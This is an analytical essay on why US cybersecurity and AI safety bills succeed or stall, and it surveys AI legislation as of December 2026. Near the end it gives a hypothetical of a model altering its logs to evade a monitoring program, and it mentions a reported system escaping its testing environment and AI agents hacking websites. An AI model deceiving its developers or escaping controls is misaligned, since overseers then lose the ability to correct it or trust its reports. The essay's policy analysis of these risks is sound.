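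Two bills outside the table offer a little more evidence. In 2017 the main industry opponent of Rob Portman's sex trafficking bill was the Internet Association, a trade group that represented Google and Facebook among others. It endorsed the bill that November, after the sponsors tightened the wording on what a website had to know but kept their remedy. PIPA, the online piracy bill, also named a specific harm but collapsed. A bill can address a narrow harm with a broad remedy, and the difference may be that Portman's critics objected to one clause while PIPA's objected to the whole method, so no change of wording could have satisfied them.

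The Cybersecurity Act is the bill whose defeat people most often blame directly on business. Kayyem and Zabierek write in *Reframing the Debate on Cybersecurity Regulations* that business groups promoted a story about big government to ensure the bill's defeat, and that the story persists. The table is consistent with that account but cannot test it. Lobbying still doesn't easily explain what happened with the renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Rand Paul has said he would like to abolish the agency CISA (*Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025). Business groups can't easily offer him anything on that subject.

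### Committees and triggering events

Only two of the nine measures, the 2015 law and the failed 2012 bill, had more than one committee writing the text in a single chamber. Of the other seven, three became law and four have not. Predicting that one-committee bills pass and the others fail would be right in four of the nine cases, while predicting that every bill fails would be right in five.

This test is less fair to the committee explanation than it looks. If members write bills to fit a single committee, bills that would have needed five are never introduced, so they can't be in the table. No one in Congress has introduced a serious bill that covers hospital security, data privacy and software liability together. Committee boundaries may have prevented one, or perhaps nobody wanted one, and we can't learn which by counting committees.

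The table weakens the simpler claim that shared jurisdiction stops bills once members have written them. Two of the stalled measures, the renewal and the privacy bill, had overwhelming support in the House committee that handled them. After that, each depended more on the consent of one or two particular people than on the cooperation of many committees.

Triggering events also match the outcome in seven cases. All four measures that became law had one, but so did two that failed, the 2012 bill and the children's safety bills. An event may be close to necessary, but it is not enough. The finding is also suspect because hackers break into something important every few months, which makes it easy to link a cyber bill that passed to a recent attack. When a bill fails, people remember the argument over it instead. According to CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber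 Threats*, the security company Check Point recorded 1,162 cyberattacks on American utilities in a single year, 75 percent more than the year before, yet Congress did not respond with general security standards.

### The must-pass vehicle

In eight of the nine cases, bills passed if they were part of a larger bill and failed if they were not. The exception is the Take It Down Act, which passed on its own. On these figures, inclusion in a larger bill explains the outcomes better than definition, committees or lobbying.

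Attachment to a must-pass bill is a weak explanation for why a measure became law, because leaders choose what goes into these bills and usually choose measures that the necessary people already support. The incident-reporting rules, for example, were left out of one must-pass bill and included in the next only after negotiators had agreed on which companies the rules would cover.

A legislative vehicle still helps a measure after members agree on it. Attaching the measure to a spending law avoids the days of Senate procedure that one objector can force, and members do not have to approve it separately. Wyden voted against the 2015 information-sharing bill in October, but once it was part of the December spending bill, a senator who shared his objection had to weigh that objection against funding the government.

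The history of the renewal separates the two effects unusually well because Congress has considered the same provision with and without agreement. Funding bills have included short extensions despite Paul's opposition, and the one President Trump signed on 3 February 2026 also covered the earlier gap retroactively (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). No bill containing the ten-year version has become law. A must-pass bill therefore seems able to overcome an objection to an extension of a few months, but not a chairman's objection to the measure itself.

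### Why some infrastructure has rules

Congress did not pass general security standards in 2012, but some industries have had mandatory ones for years. Comparing the two cases holds much of the politics constant, because the attackers, lobbies and Congress are roughly the same.

Electricity is the clearest example. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It was an accident, but in the Energy Policy Act of 2005 Congress gave a federal regulator power to enforce reliability standards on the grid, and allowed those standards to cover cybersecurity. An industry body drafts the standards, and the regulator can approve them or send them back. The regulator approved the first mandatory cybersecurity set in January 2008. Congress had therefore authorised much of what the Cybersecurity Act proposed, for one industry, seven years before that Act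 failed. The 2005 law addressed a harm that everybody recognised, and it let companies keep drafting the standards.

A 2006 spending law gave the Department of Homeland Security temporary authority over security at high-risk chemical sites, including their computers. Congress kept extending that authority. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it again, but Rand Paul objected in the Senate and the programme expired. Water systems never had many federal cybersecurity rules, and the Environmental Protection Agency soon gave up its 2023 attempt to have states check the systems' defences.

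For *An Improvised Patchwork* (2021), Sean Atkins and Chappell Lawson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology interviewed more than 40 policymakers and senior company managers to study how well the government's partnerships with such industries work. The results differed widely between sectors. The best predictors of success seemed to be how much a cyberattack threatened a company's own operations and how much pressure regulators put on the company. The nature of competition within an industry mattered too. They also report that agencies do better if they have a long relationship with a sector, some technical expertise and resources to offer.

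Atkins and Lawson ask why partnership works, not why Congress legislates, and they treat regulatory pressure as a cause rather than the thing to explain. Their findings still bear on the 2012 dispute. The Chamber argued that rules would damage cooperation between business and government, while the sponsors thought companies would neglect security without pressure. Atkins and Lawson found that cooperation worked better where there was pressure, which supports the sponsors. They also say that policy should suit each sector's size, complexity and competition, which is a reason to doubt that one statute for all sectors was the right design. Power companies, for example, are quite different from the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems, many of which are tiny.

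The threat to operations may also help explain opposition. If an attack would stop a company from selling anything, it already has a motive to protect itself, so a security standard costs it less. If the loss would fall on customers, as with stolen records, the standard is mostly an expense. This is an inference from their finding, and testing it would require comparing companies' lobbying positions. In *Integration of Effort* (2022), Atkins and Lawson start from the point that the interests of government and owners only partly overlap.

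They also doubted that ordinary regulation would solve the problem, because threats change quickly and the knowledge needed to meet them is scattered across companies and agencies. That gives some support to senators who disliked fixed standards for reasons other than loyalty to business. Consistent with the definitional view, MIT Political Science's *Defining Success and Mapping the Road Ahead* (2021) argues that the government has never clearly stated what its infrastructure policy is meant to achieve, and that the result is a patchwork.

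All this rests on what participants told two interviewers, and people in a successful partnership may credit whatever they like best about it. The dates of the laws are probably stronger evidence about Congress. Congress passed the electricity and chemical rules quickly, one industry at a time, as parts of bigger bills. The sponsors of the 2012 bill tried to cover every critical industry at once.

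### How little nine cases can settle

Nine cases cannot support much of a conclusion. If someone filled in a column of the table by tossing a coin for each measure, it would still match seven or more of the nine outcomes about 9 percent of the time. With five such columns, at least one would do so about 38 percent of the time. The real columns also overlap, so the three that match seven outcomes each are not three separate pieces of evidence.

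The way these measures were selected is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. They became famous because members agreed the subject was serious and then either fought over the bill or passed it unusually fast, so the sample leaves out bills that passed or failed with little attention. Adding the five cybersecurity laws of December 2014, which were all narrow and unopposed, would make narrowness look like a much better predictor of success, but adding the hundreds of narrow bills that nobody opposed and nobody scheduled would make it look like a worse one.

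Anyone who codes these bills already knows whether they passed, and this can bias the coding. Members gave at least two quite different reasons for the TikTok law, but a coder might still call the harm it addresses "narrow" because the law passed. A better study would draw a random sample of bills, as Baumgartner and his colleagues did with lobbying issues, and give coders only the text and committee record as of the day each bill left committee.

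A recorded House vote on restoring the duty of care to the children's bill could separate the explanations without a large study. It would show how many members reject that definition of who must act, and how many have never had the chance to vote for it. Supporters could force a vote by getting 218 members to sign a discharge petition, which takes a bill away from its committee. If the duty of care won easily, House leaders would be the obstacle, and the definitional view would lose one of its best examples.

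Testing the lobbying explanation requires a broad bill that industry supports. The House Republicans' privacy bills of 2026 come close, since companies have wanted a single national standard for years. If such a bill fails despite support from the main companies, that would weaken the claim that industry opposition stopped the earlier ones. For the older cases, papers from Senate offices would help. Whip counts from July 2012, taken before and after the Chamber of Commerce's letter, would be better evidence of the Chamber's influence than speeches about it.

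The states offer a rough test of these explanations. About 20 of them have passed comprehensive privacy laws since California did so in 2018. Their legislatures face the same companies and the same arguments about harm, but most can pass a bill by simple majority, and one party usually controls both chambers and the governorship. That suggests the number of veto points in Washington matters a great deal. Lobbying may still matter too. Reuters reported in 2021 that an early draft of Virginia's law had come from an Amazon lobbyist, and several states later followed Virginia's model. The state laws also show that a privacy bill passes more easily if the companies find it acceptable.

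States have gone further than Congress on children's safety, but their laws have faced court challenges. California's law requiring online services to consider children's interests in their design passed the state senate in 2022 without a vote against, and NetChoice later got it suspended. If Congress enacted the Senate's version of KOSA, NetChoice would almost certainly sue, and the ruling would show whether House Republicans were right to worry that the duty of care might be unconstitutional.

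## AI bills in Congress as of December 2026

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. Members have introduced a series of bills since the summer of 2026, but by 4 December the measures closest to becoming law were three restrictions on China's access to AI chips, which party leaders had agreed to put into the annual defence bill. Any bill still pending on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats, who won the November midterm elections, will control both chambers from that day, but President Trump can still veto what they pass.

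### Polls, warnings and a long recess

A Quinnipiac poll found that 91 percent of Americans want safety guardrails for AI and that 74 percent distrust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). In exit polls, more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Hickok and Rotenberg's *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). Legislators can't tell from either figure what to write into law, because "guardrails" can mean almost anything, and someone angry about an electricity bill could give the exit pollster the same answer as someone afraid of human extinction.

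Alarm in Congress peaked in September 2026, after several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked Senate leaders for a vote on their AI testing bill, citing "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Ted Lieu promoted a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would make companies build a human-operated "kill switch" into their AI systems. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, prepared a kill switch bill in the Senate. The sponsors were promoting their bills with a phrase that critics had used to attack a cybersecurity bill in 2010.

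CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) found that none of the three main Senate bills, from Kennedy, Hawley and Bernie Sanders, had a timetable for a vote.

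The administration has done more than Trump's post would suggest. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, dates a shift in the White House's attitude to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. In June Trump signed an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, the most capable ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. It describes the administration's current practice as, in effect, requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. If so, a statute would still add rules that the next President could not simply drop.

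### Which harms have bills

On 19 November John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader about AI. The letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026) mentions young people who cannot get a first job, families' energy bills, farmers' water, cyberattacks, biological threats, war, blackouts, extreme inequality and AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. It leaves out two common worries, chatbots that harm children and competition with China.

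Congress has moved furthest on AI bills that protect children. The House's KIDS Act includes rules for chatbots, and the Senate Commerce Committee has approved two chatbot bills and one on AI toys. The Senate has also passed the DEFIANCE Act, on sexual deepfakes. All of these bills address harms with identifiable victims, and many of the victims' parents have testified.

The proposals on jobs would mostly gather information about AI's effects. A draft House bill from June would require employers giving advance notice of mass layoffs to disclose when AI was a "substantial factor", estimate the share of job losses it caused, and describe any retraining they had offered. The Labor Department would publish forecasts for at least 15 occupations that AI is likely to affect. It would also study a programme to help displaced workers, but the bill would give workers no new benefit. Sanders's plan,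 announced in June, goes much further: the government would take a 50 percent stake in the major AI firms and perhaps pay dividends to the public, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Trump said the same week that he would discuss government stakes with the companies.

Energy costs featured heavily in the midterm campaigns, but the June draft hardly addresses them. It would order a review of liquid cooling for data centres and a separate report on federal laws that unduly burden AI infrastructure, including energy. The premise of the second report is that energy rules hold back AI, whereas Hickenlooper blamed AI for high energy bills in his letter. Constantin's *Congress's AI bill pile-up* (2026) reported that members introduced other bills on data centres in July, in the same week as bills to use AI against childhood cancer and tax fraud.

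What members call frontier bills usually cover the remaining harms together: catastrophe, loss of control, and the use of AI to make weapons or break into computers. These bills have caused the longest fight, much of it over state law.

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate, tying the moratorium to federal broadband money and negotiating a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, fearing that it would still block state laws protecting children, and offered an amendment to strike the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate adopted her amendment by 99 to 1.

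That vote total overstates opposition to the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to strike it once the deal had collapsed, so the total includes senators who wanted to override state laws but had lost. The vote did show that few senators would defend a ban on state rules when Congress offered no federal rules to replace them.

*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill and gave up in December. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A President cannot cancel state laws by order, so the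 task force has to persuade judges that existing federal law or the Constitution already forbids them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, joined by two more members of each party. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue that train frontier models would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, they would also have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. Private firms called independent verification organisations would check their work under licence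 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. The draft would raise CAISI's budget from $15 million a year to $100 million. It would also protect employees who report violations.

In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. They could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws on privacy, civil rights and product liability would still apply. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), also from Trahan's office, California could no longer make developers publish summaries of their training data, for example. The same document says that three state laws on frontier safety, in California, New York and Illinois, would be "federalized", meaning that their main duties would become national and state attorneys general would help enforce them. However, Roll Call's *Bipartisan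 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

Three other House Democrats, Lieu, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, who led the party's AI commission, rejected the draft the same day. They said that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for discussion. The AFL-CIO, the largest union federation, and the ACLU opposed the preemption clause. So did Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group for AI regulation, whose president, Brad Carson, complained that the bill turned a minimum standard into a federal maximum.

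Several of these critics liked the rest of the draft. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control. Bullock judged it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good. The dispute was mainly over what to give up in exchange for the federal rules.

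Republican leaders did not embrace the draft either. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, supported preemption but said he would look to Brett Guthrie's Energy and Commerce Committee for a bill. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the relevant subcommittee but hold no leadership posts on the full committee. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

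### The FRONTIER Act and its revision

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), again with three sponsors from each party. They left out the earlier provisions on jobs, research and renewing the 2015 information-sharing law. They also dropped the whistleblower protection, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that employees would have no way to report violations.

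The Act defines the harm it covers more precisely than most technology bills do. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone develop or release a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition would cover a model teaching a terrorist group to grow a pathogen that killed 60 people, unless the information was already public. It would not cover a chatbot encouraging one teenager to kill himself, or the loss of 100,000 jobs.

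The duties increase with a company's size:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass an annual audit |
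| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Submit to continuous assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the rules and could raise these thresholds. The summary mentions no power to lower them, which could matter if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

Verification organisations would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That comparison is hard to leave to auditors, because two of them could weigh the same model's value to medical research against a small chance of mass deaths and reach different answers.

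If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it provisionally for 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so the Act would limit the White House as well as the companies.

As introduced, the bill barred states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on AI developers. On 19 November, two weeks after the election, Trahan announced a revision that would let more protective state laws stand. California, for example, could require faster incident reports than Congress did. Ten days later, Trahan had not released the full text. She says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the new version, according to Hashim and colleagues.

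### Tougher bills since the election

Two stronger bills followed in the week of 30 November. Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even within the company. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

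The draft also addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. CAISI could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They call the bill the strongest of the current proposals but object that most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

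Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would create a licensing system and bar companies from releasing advanced models without approval.

Hawley and Blumenthal's older bill, from September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, which already runs the laboratories that look after nuclear weapons. Companies could not deploy an advanced model without taking part.

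| Bill | Harm named | Who is covered | Who enforces | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | CAISI, federal and state attorneys general | No state rules on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | The same, tied to weapons, unsupervised crimes or loss of control | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general | July: no new state duties on the same subjects. November: stricter state laws survive |
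| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Unacceptably dangerous models, including through automated AI research | Frontier developers | CAISI and the Secretary of Commerce | Stricter state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Dangerous advanced models | Developers of advanced models | Commerce Department, using outside verifiers | Stricter state laws survive |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Loss of control, weaponisation and threats to infrastructure, among others | Developers of advanced models | Energy Department | No preemption clause |

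Six months after the June draft, none of the three newest bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The election explains part of it, since Democrats no longer need to make concessions to win Republican leaders' support in the House. They will still need Republican votes in the Senate, where Hickenlooper expects at most 56 Democratic seats, four short of the 60 needed for cloture.

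Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to ban superintelligent AI instead of supervising it. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw AI systems that surpass humans and those with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The article's main objection is that the list of precursor traits would cover existing products. By November Casar was calling a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Hickenlooper suggests considering such a ban in his letter, and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who is running for majority leader, supports one.

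### Chip exports in the defence bill

AI developers need very large numbers of specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported that in July 2026 members moved to add three bills on China's access to these chips to the defence authorisation. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify where their advanced chips are, to prevent smuggling. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines, some of which come from allied countries such as the Netherlands.

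Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften these provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia, had called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor with a scientific background, said Nvidia's own representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

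Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) describes the scandal that then broke over an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy. Huang resigned in November, and Nvidia reinstated him within two weeks. At hearings in early December, he said he had not known that the woman might be an intelligence asset or that her company was diverting Nvidia chips to China. Members of both parties openly doubted him.

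On 3 December, the day Huang faced the Senate Banking Committee, its chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, agreed to let the three bills into the defence authorisation. His was the last consent leaders needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The scandal probably helped, since industry had spent the autumn trying to get the provisions removed, but they had already been candidates for the defence bill for four months. Congress had not yet voted on the final text.

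### Who would write the laws

Van Hollen says that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate, much as members used to say of cybersecurity. In September, Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate the Senate's work on AI (Keith, 2026). Lieu privately proposed one for the House. Hickenlooper's version would "complement the work of our other relevant committees", which leaves open whether it could write bills itself.

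Van Hollen prefers a joint committee, with members from both chambers. He would also advance existing bipartisan bills immediately and have the standing committees step up their oversight of the industry, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026). Joint committees are usually weak, and of the permanent ones in modern times, only the former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills to the floor. Both chambers would also have to agree to create a joint committee, whereas the Senate can set up a select committee alone.

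Leaders of the standing committees object to a new panel. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's plan for cybersecurity committees faced the same opposition in 2020. Chuck Schumer, who is defending his post as Democratic leader, seems to side with the chairs. His spokesperson told Newsweek that he had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an agenda they could start in January. In one tally of the 56 senators, 16 backed Schumer, six backed Van Hollen, three opposed Schumer without backing another candidate, and 31 were undecided or had unclear positions.

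Schumer's record on AI is part of that contest. In 2023 he held a series of private forums where company executives and other experts briefed senators, and in 2024 he published a roadmap based on them. No comprehensive law followed. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected to the private format at the time and now ask the next leader to do this work in public hearings. Hearings would make each witness's interests visible, though they alone would not settle who writes the bill.

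Among House Democrats, Lieu's commission promised Hakeem Jeffries, now the Speaker-designate, an AI framework by the end of the year. The new majority may put much of its early effort into investigations instead of legislation. Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026) lists plans to examine Nvidia, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House, among other subjects.

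### Money on every side

Frontier AI developers still spend much less on lobbying than the platforms do. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about a ninth of Meta's total. Trade groups do more of the lobbying on state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that federal preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the government by 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, though the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. In May, the group also asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

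Elections have attracted far larger sums. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that wants a single, light national AI standard, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's frontier safety law, and it planned to spend millions against his campaign for Congress. Meta set up its own committees and put about $65 million into state races.

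On the other side, Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026. Advocacy spending has also targeted people trying to compromise. In the week of the June draft, ARI began an advertising campaign in Massachusetts urging Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". Five months later she changed her bill in the direction ARI wanted, although the election and objections from her own party also pushed her that way.

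Transformer expects far more AI-related political spending in the 2028 campaign than in the midterms. Rich AI companies and their investors are funding both sides of the fight over AI regulation, unlike in the 2012 cybersecurity fight, when the main business lobby opposed regulation and no comparable group spent money to support it.

### What the companies propose

In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal AI framework that included tests for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a "procurement gate", which would make safety a condition of selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) replied that the blueprint "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence", because its most important requirements depend on testing methods that do not exist yet. Congress would first have to get someone to develop those methods.

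Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a stricter proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Labs would have to accept outside testing and evaluators on their premises, the government could block risky training, and a company might wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable in general, since established companies can afford compliance more easily than newcomers. But Trump had made nearly the opposite complaint in September, asking why industry leaders would call for regulation that could bankrupt them.

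On 30 November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise those limits only as safeguards improve. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

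The bills share a practical difficulty with timing. The FRONTIER Act would give an official whose position does not yet exist 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing the verifiers. The SAFE AI Act would allow 18 months for most of its provisions, and its supporters already worry that this is too slow.

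## What the record predicts for AI coalitions

Nobody yet knows whether the AI bills will pass, so they are a fairer test of the explanations for earlier failures than bills already decided. Democrats, who will run both chambers in the next Congress (January 2027 to January 2029), argue that the rapid growth of AI demands action, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

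Most of the bills will fail whichever explanation is right, so a failure is weak evidence for either. Suppose someone who blames missing threat definitions gives a broad bill on frontier developers a 10 percent chance of passing in that Congress. Someone who blames ordinary gridlock gives it 25 percent, roughly the rate at which Congress has acted on prominent issues in its least productive recent terms. If the bill fails, the result favours the first view by a ratio of only 1.2 (0.90 to 0.75). If it passes, the result favours the second by 2.5 (0.25 to 0.10). Surprising results are more informative, so it helps to write down in advance which results would be surprising.

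### Predictions that could turn out wrong

| Supposed obstacle | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing threat definitions | Narrow bills with a named victim pass first, and broad coalitions split when a draft lists harms | Coalitions agree on the harms and split over something else |
| Divided committees | A new committee that can write AI bills speeds them up, and one that only coordinates does not | Bills clear their committees and then stall |
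| Lobbying | Bills that the largest developers accept move, and others do not | Congress enacts a rule that the affected companies fought |
| Ordinary gridlock | Measures pass if leaders put them in a must-pass bill | A measure that leaders want falls out of a must-pass bill |

The Take It Down Act is law, while no general bill on frontier developers has had a floor vote. This fits the definitional prediction that narrow bills will advance first, but gridlock would produce the same order, because small bills are easier to move. The other half of the prediction, that coalitions will split over what counts as a harm, has done badly. The coalition behind the June draft of the Great American AI Act split on the day the draft was released, mainly over state law. Some critics thought the draft did too little, but the unions, the ACLU and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) did not dispute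 that the catastrophes it covered were harms.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September, so whatever held them up came after the committee stage. But that covers only a few working weeks and leaves out bills that members never wrote because too many chairs would have had a say. A new AI committee would also test whether divided jurisdiction slows bills, but the result would be hard to interpret because the committee would arrive with a new majority that wants AI bills anyway. A panel that could coordinate but not write bills might be a better test. If AI bills began to move faster under it, the cause would have to be something other than a change in jurisdiction.

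Whether the lobbying prediction holds depends on which companies count as industry. Nvidia and AMD fought the chip provisions that leaders have agreed to put in the defence bill. If Congress enacts them, that will disprove the simple claim that industry can block what it dislikes. But Nvidia was unusually weak by December, and Anthropic has long argued for tighter export controls, so there was industry money on both sides. For rules on AI developers, the prediction can only be tested on a bill that the largest companies all accept or all oppose, and there may not be one.

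Gridlock has already stopped one AI proposal, a block on state AI laws that Congress dropped from both the budget bill and the defence bill in 2025. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republican lawmakers were still seeking support for the measure in November. President Trump had also publicly demanded a single federal standard. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, concludes that overriding state laws will take a bipartisan bargain even with all three branches of government involved. As with the ten-year renewal of the information-sharing law, attaching the proposal to a must-pass bill was not enough to overcome strong objections.

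### The FRONTIER Act under each explanation

Representative Lori Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act changes how the bill treats state law. The July version, which she wrote with Jay Obernolte, is the best guide to the bill's other provisions.

Incident reporting is the part with the widest agreement. The July summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

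- someone steals or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Some incidents would have to be reported even if no one was hurt. Suppose a company uses a model to write internal code and finds that it has been altering its logs so that a monitoring program will not stop it. If the deception showed enough added risk, the company would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, the same deadline as in CIRCIA, the 2022 cyber law. The company would not have to report the deception if its researchers had set up a test to see whether the model would do this.

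People support the bill for quite different reasons. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, pointed to an advanced system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week, and said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to Congresswoman Trahan's office. Obernolte wanted clear rules for developers and a uniform standard in place of a patchwork of state ones, according to his office. In *What They're Saying*, a release from Trahan's office, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, liked the bill because it would "leave the rest of the ecosystem alone". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. Bullock and Hammond would probably disagree about much else, but they don't have to settle that to support a duty to report a stolen model.

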